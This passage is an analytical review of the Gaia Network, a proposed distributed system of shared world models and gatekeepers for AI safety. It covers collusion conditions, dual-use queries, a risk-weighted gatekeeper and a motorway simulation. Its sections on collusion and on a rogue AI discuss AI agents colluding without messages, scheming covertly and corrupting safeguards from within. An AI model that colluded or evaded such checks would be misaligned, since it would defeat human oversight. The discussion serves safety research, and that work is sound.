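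A worse case is a model that gives the true hypothesis a prior probability of zero, because under Bayes' rule no data can then raise it. Leventov and Kaufmann call this a "belief singularity" and acknowledge that it defeats the reversibility on which their resilience argument depends. Careful modellers seldom assign a zero explicitly, but they often do so implicitly by choosing too simple a structure. The primer's maize model, for instance, assumes that the effect of rain is linear, so it rules out a yield that peaks in moderately wet years and falls in very wet ones, however many harvests it is fitted to.

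In response, the authors propose putting higher-order models on the network to compare and revise the structure of other models. This would help if somebody supplied a better structure to compare. That is more likely on a network that allows rival models than in a system with one official model, though there is no guarantee that anybody will think of the right alternative.

Leventov and Kaufmann are also unsure whether ordinary Bayesian models are good enough for reasoning about risk, and are open to Davidad's view that infra-Bayesian methods may be critical for combining judgements of risk. These methods work with a set of probability distributions and judge an action by its worst expected result across the set. A farm that could not tell whether the report of 30 per cent was honest might keep both the 11.4 and the 25.4 estimates, and take out a loan only if it could repay it under either.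 An ordinary Bayesian would put a probability on the report's honesty and average over the two cases. The infra-Bayesian approach is more cautious when nobody can justify that probability, but someone still has to decide which distributions belong in the set.

Elsewhere in the post they consider loosening the rules instead, so that agents could use any "energy-based" model, which scores how well possible states fit together and need not produce proper probabilities. This would admit many more kinds of AI system, but it would weaken the convergence argument, because that argument depends on agents updating by Bayes' rule, and precision weighting has no clear meaning for scores that are not probabilities.

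### Collusion

The authors acknowledge that Gaia agents could, in theory, collude against humanity and the rest of the living world, but they believe a well-designed mechanism could rule this out with very high certainty. They say the network embodies, or could accommodate, six principles proposed by Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about how to use powerful AI without having to trust it. They add that the principles still need to be formally proved and the mechanisms developed.

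Drexler's argument, which he reprinted from an earlier report in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, is that designers can arrange conditions under which collusion fails even among very capable and self-interested AI systems. His six conditions fit the Gaia Network unevenly:

| Condition that disrupts collusion | How the Gaia Network compares |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Good fit, if adoption is wide |
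| One defector can spoil the plan | Possible, if users consult rival models |
| Participants differ in history and aims | Good fit at first, though shared priors make models more alike |
| Information flows only through limited channels | Poor fit with an open protocol for querying and updating |
| One-off decisions that others can barely observe | Poor fit with continuous updating and a permanent record |
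| Participants lack shared knowledge of their situation | Poor fit with a network built to share knowledge |

The last three conditions conflict with features that make the network useful. Restricting who can query whom would help, but it would also make the network less open. Drexler was writing about question-answering systems whose designers can control what information the systems receive, and he assumed fixed models that carry no memory from one problem to the next. Nobody would have that control over an open network, and its agents are supposed to keep learning.

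The agents may also be less diverse than they appear. If a few AI models write most of them, they may share the same blind spots. Very capable systems might also cooperate without exchanging messages by predicting what the others will do, which would be especially easy for copies of one system. So the claim that the network already embodies all six principles seems too strong, and the authors' wording, "amenable to", is easier to defend.

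### The question about dangerous information

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* called the network a potentially powerful tool and asked how the authors would regulate it to stop bad actors from acquiring dual-use information, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends. A respondent from the authors' side replied that collusion detection and trust modelling did not follow automatically from the basic architecture, and that nobody had yet developed the mechanisms. The respondent thought they were feasible, largely because of Drexler's principles, but called this "a research bet". The respondent added that the network would need traditional governance for a very long time, perhaps forever, and that many questions about ownership, intellectual property and law enforcement remained open.

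Most of this does not address dual-use information. A trust model protects users from false contributions, but dual-use information is dangerous because it is true. Anti-collusion measures stop AI systems from conspiring, but a person looking for a harmful method can still send a query. In one of the primer's examples, a food company simulates how pests might spread through its supply chain so that it can invest in protection. Someone with the same access could use the simulation to find where a pest would do the most damage.

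Only the remark about governance is relevant to the reader's concern, and it is too general to settle much. It doesn't specify who could ask which questions, who would review sensitive models before publication or who could refuse a query. The primer mentions suppliers giving a company "limited access" to their models, so the authors evidently expect some form of permissions. But permissions on individual models may not be enough, because a decision engine could combine several harmless results into a dangerous one.

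Leventov and Kaufmann rely on an append-only record to keep attackers from erasing good knowledge, but it would also make a dangerous result hard to withdraw once published. Restricting access to old entries would reduce that risk without deleting them, but only for copies the network still controlled. The LessWrong thread ended with that one reply, and the reader did not say whether it was satisfactory.

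## Whether the network would reduce the risk from advanced AI

Even with sound models and honest contributors, the network would make advanced AI safer only if it limited what AI systems could do. Leventov and Kaufmann write that it could check an AI's planned actions and stop the dangerous ones. They also write that even without such checks, an economy that ran on the network would leave a rogue AI less room to act in secret.

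### A distributed gatekeeper

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed an "AI scientist", a probabilistic model of the world that would act as a gatekeeper for all AI agents. It would estimate the risk of every high-stakes action an agent planned and intervene when the risk was too high. In the primer, *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann and Leventov accept this aim but expect that building one comprehensive model from scratch would be slow and extremely expensive. They argue that the network's decision engines could do the same job by querying models that farms, companies and scientists had already built for their own purposes.

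In its simplest form, the calculation is an average over rival models:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) = \sum_{M} w_M \, P(\text{harm} \mid a, M)$$

Here *a* is the planned action and *w* is the weight the gatekeeper gives to model *M*. The decision engine would simulate the action under each model. It would define harm using the preferences and safety limits that users had already entered to get help with their own decisions. Bengio wants the gatekeeper to account for its own uncertainty, and keeping rival models in the sum is one way to do that.

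The network has to contain models of the dangers that matter, including dangers no one has yet observed. Suppose that all but one of its models predict no harm from an action, and the remaining model, which has a weight of 2 per cent, predicts a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The weighted average risk is 1 per cent, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 0.1 per cent would block the action. Without that model, the estimate would be zero and the action would go ahead.

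The weights matter just as much. If a trust model gave the alarming model a weight of 0.1 per cent, the estimated risk would be 0.05 per cent and the gatekeeper would allow the action. An AI company that could choose its own gatekeeper would have a reason to pick a lenient one. A gatekeeper could instead act on the most pessimistic model available, but then anyone could block a harmless action by publishing a model that predicts serious harm from it.

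Kaufmann and Leventov say that perhaps the design's most important feature is that none of its parts is specific to AI safety. People would build the models and share their preferences because it would help them farm, invest or do research, and protection from AI would be a "fringe benefit". They conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on safety funders or political will.

This is plausible for risks that ordinary businesses already care about, such as crop failure or a broken supply chain, but much less so for an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Few companies need a detailed model of either, and those that have one would have good reasons not to publish it. Everyday preferences are also a poor substitute for a definition of catastrophe. Leventov told Covarrubias that much work remained on how to combine and weight people's preferences, and on who counts as a stakeholder.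 He also said that a small arrow labelled "Review and oversight" on the network's diagram represented a great deal of unfinished work.

Finally, the gatekeeper needs the AI's real plans and the power to stop the AI, and better models of the world do not provide either.

### Less room for a rogue AI

Leventov and Kaufmann also argue that the network would be a "civilisational safety net". In the first post, *Gaia Network*, they say it would help even if nobody built anything like Bengio's AI scientist before rogue AIs became dangerous, provided that a significant part of the economy ran on the network. A rogue AI would find it harder to scheme or to accumulate resources covertly, because the network would be transparent and hard to fool with false models, and would have mechanisms against collusion.

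This claim requires less capable models than the gatekeeper does, since nobody has to predict the effects of each action. But it requires wider adoption, because most of the places where an AI could get money, computing power or helpers would have to join the network in time. Covering half the economy would not necessarily halve the danger, because a rogue AI needs only enough unobserved activity for its own purposes and could look for it in the other half. The claim also relies on anti-collusion mechanisms that nobody had developed.

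Another difficulty is that companies would keep their raw records private, and an unusual purchase of computer chips might leave no visible trace. Leventov's answer to the general problem of proving things about private data is zero-knowledge computation, a family of cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. He told Covarrubias that these methods were the only way to prove things like a "lack of deceit" without some kind of surveillance. He also doubted that governments could rely on auditing data centres for long, and asked what they would do once anyone could train a dangerous AI on a $1,000 chip.

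Covarrubias replied that the best existing proposals for governing computing power already rely on very specific kinds of mathematics, not on blockchains. Neither of them discussed a more basic limit of cryptographic proofs, which can show that a company's declared results follow from its declared data but not that the company has declared everything.

A rogue AI, like a human attacker, could use the network to plan by querying it through a person or company that looked legitimate. The network would reduce the risk overall only if it helped defenders notice such planning more than it helped the AI plan.

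### Why AI companies would comply

Both claims hold only if the companies that build advanced AI cooperate or somebody makes them. On the EA Forum, Covarrubias wrote that the problems of governing AI would remain even if there were plenty of time and the whole "Herculean effort" succeeded. He asked why companies developing general AI would want to stick to this way of building systems.

Leventov began his answer with "IDK", then suggested that companies might become convinced that the approach was safe, or that a broad consensus in favour of systems like Gaia might coerce them, possibly by economic means. He called this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all took a precaution but each has a reason to leave it to others. He added that one could ask the same question about any AI safety agenda and get the same answer. He said that Gaia did not claim to solve governance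 in general and would rely on other projects, including those OpenAI had funded to explore democratic input into AI.

He is right that no safety method works in a company that refuses to use it. But some methods would help a company even if no other company adopted them. If researchers find a better way to test a model for deception, a company that uses it would benefit immediately and might sell a more reliable product. The first company to adopt a Gaia gatekeeper would get little protection because of the cold start problem. It is also easier for an inspector to check whether a company ran a particular test than whether every important action went through a gatekeeper, because the second check requires finding any actions that bypassed it.

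Leventov could have given a stronger answer in one respect. Covarrubias asked about a way of *developing* AI, and companies would strongly resist replacing their neural networks with models whose parameters people can read. With a gatekeeper, a company could keep its neural network and add a check between the network and the outside world, which is a much smaller change.

Economic coercion could also work in some circumstances. Shops follow the card companies' security rules because they depend on card payments, and banks or suppliers on a large Gaia Network could likewise refuse to deal with any AI agent that lacked an approved gatekeeper. But the network would first have to become nearly indispensable, and the pressure would not reach AI systems that a company used only for its own research. Coercion would also require deliberate decisions by banks, suppliers or governments, which is hard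 to reconcile with the primer's claim that safety would come about without political will. Ordinary incentives might produce the models, but someone would still have to insist that AI companies consult them.

In *Open Agency model can solve the AI regulation dilemma* (2023), Leventov had already considered what regulators might do. He wanted to prevent AI from helping people make bioweapons or plan terrorist attacks, but without imposing approval rules so strict that only a few companies could survive them. He proposed an open agency made up of separate AI services, each dedicated to one part of a world model, such as virology, rocketry or macroeconomics. Regulators could then presumably put tight limits on the virology service and leave most of the others alone. However, the industry would have to sell specialised services instead of general models, so Covarrubias's question about the companies'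 motives applies even more strongly here.

### The pressure towards general AI

In an appendix to *Gaia Network*, Leventov and Kaufmann identify a way the network could make matters worse. If it admitted artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean agents with general abilities and a broad awareness of their own situation, those agents might defeat its protections against collusion. They leave open whether the network should admit AGI, and think the question need not be settled for the first version. They also note that OAA would deliberately limit the spread of general agents, partly by monitoring computing power.

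Gaia's open competition rewards whoever builds the most useful agents. The authors acknowledge that this creates stronger pressure to turn Gaia agents into AGIs, and that one could see it as an extra risk compared with OAA, at least until there are better safeguards against collusion or better measurements of the danger.

Agents earn credit for each model they help improve, which rewards them for understanding more of the world. An agent that models only a farm's soil can improve other soil models, while one that also understands weather, grain prices and the farmer's finances can improve many more. The protocol's entry rules would do little to prevent agents from broadening in this way, because they set no upper limit on an agent's abilities.

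The safety net could not observe an AGI operating outside the network, but an AGI admitted to it might corrupt the safety net from within. Leventov and Kaufmann do not decide whether AGIs should be admitted.

### The request for a prototype

Covarrubias had seen Gaia as a solution looking for a problem. Leventov replied with the example of the Collective Intelligence Project, which set out to improve governance in general and later moved into AI safety, where it worked with OpenAI. Covarrubias found this "decently convincing" and wondered whether he had been too quick to liken Gaia to projects that merely rebrand themselves. He told Leventov that some of his pushback was right, but he still did not feel good about Gaia's feasibility.

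He also thought a convincing prototype could address his doubts about whether something like Gaia would emerge "by default". He did not press the point because he believed the authors were working on a prototype. In the thread's last comment, one of the authors confirmed that they were, "along a few different lines", and asked what evidence from a prototype would change his mind.

To support the "by default" argument, a prototype would have to show that independent organisations gain enough from pooling their models to justify the effort. The Fangorn pilot did not measure this. To support the gatekeeper claim, a prototype would have to show that a gatekeeper drawing on many people's imperfect models can recognise a dangerous plan. Kaufmann and three colleagues later ran an experiment relevant to part of that claim.

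### Gatekeepers in a driving simulation

In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested gatekeepers on a simulated motorway. Each run had twelve background vehicles that changed lanes aggressively and twelve test cars that could drive in either of two styles. "Hotshot" cars tailgated and forced their way into gaps, while "Defensive" cars kept their distance.

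The researchers compared four set-ups, each over 1,200 runs of up to 80 time steps. Two had no gatekeepers, with all the test cars driving as Hotshots in one and defensively in the other. In the other two set-ups, gatekeepers controlled the driving style of four test cars or all twelve. The controlled cars started as Hotshots, and any others remained Hotshots throughout.

Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, looking ten steps ahead, and estimated the risk. It then averaged its estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers, so a car might slow down because of the risk to its neighbours. The car switched to Defensive driving if the average rose above 2.2 and switched back once it fell below 1.8. The gap between the two limits kept cars from switching rapidly back and forth.

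The researchers scored each set-up by its loss, which combined speed, safe distances and crashes (lower is better). The all-Hotshot fleet was faster than the Defensive one but crashed much more often and had a higher average loss. With gatekeepers in all twelve test cars, the loss was lower than in either fleet without them, most clearly around step 25. In the first half of the run, these cars were about as fast as the Hotshots and nearly as careful as the Defensive cars. Usually only 10 to 40 per cent of the test cars were driving defensively at a time.

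The crash results were less favourable. With four gatekeepers, there were slightly fewer crashes than in the all-Hotshot fleet. With twelve, the fleet matched the Defensive one for the first half of the run and then did worse. Making every car drive defensively would therefore have been at least as good for avoiding crashes. The gatekeepers' advantage was combining speed with caution, which is less valuable where a single failure would be catastrophic than it is on a road. Walters and colleagues point out that people who want fewer crashes could raise the penalty for them. Somebody would still have to choose the right penalty, and in the experiment the researchers set both the penalty and the risk limit by rule of thumb.

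The result for four cars is somewhat relevant to Covarrubias's question because it suggests that gatekeepers can help a little before everyone has one, but the cars in that test had to obey their gatekeepers.

The experiment also left out the part of the theory that was supposed to make a gatekeeper humble. The full risk measure adds up, over future steps, how badly the predicted outcomes fit people's preferences, together with a term for uncertainty:

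$$\mathcal{G} = \sum_{k=0}^{\tau} \gamma^{k}\left(E_k \pm \frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}_k\right) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{k=0}^{\tau} \gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_k]$$

On the left, *E* measures the mismatch with preferences, *H* is the uncertainty term, *β* sets the balance between them, and *γ* gives later steps less weight. The sign of *H* depends on the purpose. A research planner might reward uncertain options because they offer a chance to learn, while a safety system would normally penalise them. In the simulation, the gatekeepers could observe everything relevant, and the researchers assumed their measure of loss was correct. They therefore dropped *H*, which left the expression on the right, where *L* is the loss. They acknowledge that this is ordinary expected utility, discounted over time. The experiment shows that looking ahead and switching styles can work, but it doesn't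 test the free-energy approach against simpler measures of risk.

The motorway experiment also did not test a Gaia Network. The gatekeepers shared only their risk estimates, and did not learn separate models, pool posteriors, judge sources or earn credit. Walters and colleagues contrast their approach with safety proposals that need huge amounts of data or very complex models of the world, since people would only have to state which outcomes they prefer. But a gatekeeper also has to predict those outcomes, which was very easy in the experiment because the gatekeepers' simulations reliably showed how the traffic behaved. The cars also did not try to deceive the gatekeepers, and looking ten steps ahead is better suited to detecting an imminent collision than an AI that gains power slowly through steps that each look harmless.

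### The project since 2024

A complete paper, an engineering roadmap and a research roadmap were promised "soon" in the first post. None had appeared among Leventov's LessWrong posts by March 2026, or on his EA Forum page by February 2026. When Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues described the Gaia protocol in February 2025, they cited only the two original posts, which suggests that no fuller account existed then.

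In February 2024, Walters joined a research programme for newcomers to AI safety, where he worked with Kaufmann and Leventov on using a shared causal model of the world to measure and improve the safety of AI systems. That project probably led to the driving experiment. In the first half of 2024, Kaufmann also presented Gaia as "distributed planetary-scale AI safety" in a seminar series on AI with quantitative safety guarantees, according to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024). Justice Sefas, who also co-wrote the driving study, spoke about gatekeepers in the same series. Gaia was an ambitious choice for the series, because its authors had put off formal guarantees in order to start sooner.

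Leventov's own claims became more cautious. In *Differential knowledge interconnection* (2024), he argued that AI is more likely to do good when it helps connect what different people and organisations know, especially about how their decisions affect others. He presented the Gaia Network as one name for the structures this would need, described its technical details as "still up for a debate" and expected several alternatives to coexist. He also warned that a worldwide surveillance regime could have fully connected knowledge without caring about anyone's welfare. This seriously qualifies the safety-net argument, which relies on transparency for protection. He still favoured connecting knowledge gradually, but wrote that he was "not at all sure" of his conclusions.

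By June 2025 he had turned to personal agents, AI assistants that people run for themselves instead of renting from a large company. He argued that new institutions for the age of AI would probably remain theories or prototypes until enough people and organisations had capable agents of their own to take part. In a footnote he named Gaia, which Kaufmann and collaborators at the research group Gaia Lab were developing, as one such institution. This is a different approach to the cold start problem, in which the users come before the network.

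Gaia Lab's stated goals have moved closer to the general AI that worried the authors in 2023. In March 2025, the lab's entry in a German research directory, ErUM-Data-Hub's *GAIA Lab*, listed its aim as "safe and beneficial" AGI. By July, the entry described a network of world models "asymptotically approaching a general intelligence", meant to reduce the risk of disasters that spread when misaligned AI agents communicate. The lab may consider a network that becomes generally intelligent as a whole safer than a network of individual AGIs. But having general intelligence as the goal makes it harder to postpone deciding whether to admit general agents.

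In March 2026, Leventov's profile still invited people to join the Gaia Consortium. By then, the two larger plans that Gaia was meant to make cheaper were being pursued through a dedicated programme and a dedicated organisation. Lakin and colleagues now direct readers interested in OAA to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's research agency ARIA. The programme has funded work including *AI in a vat* (2025), a study of the limits on building efficient world models for testing AI agents. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop his own proposal, Scientist AI. Both efforts rely on the kind of dedicated safety funding that Kaufmann and Leventov had hoped to make unnecessary.
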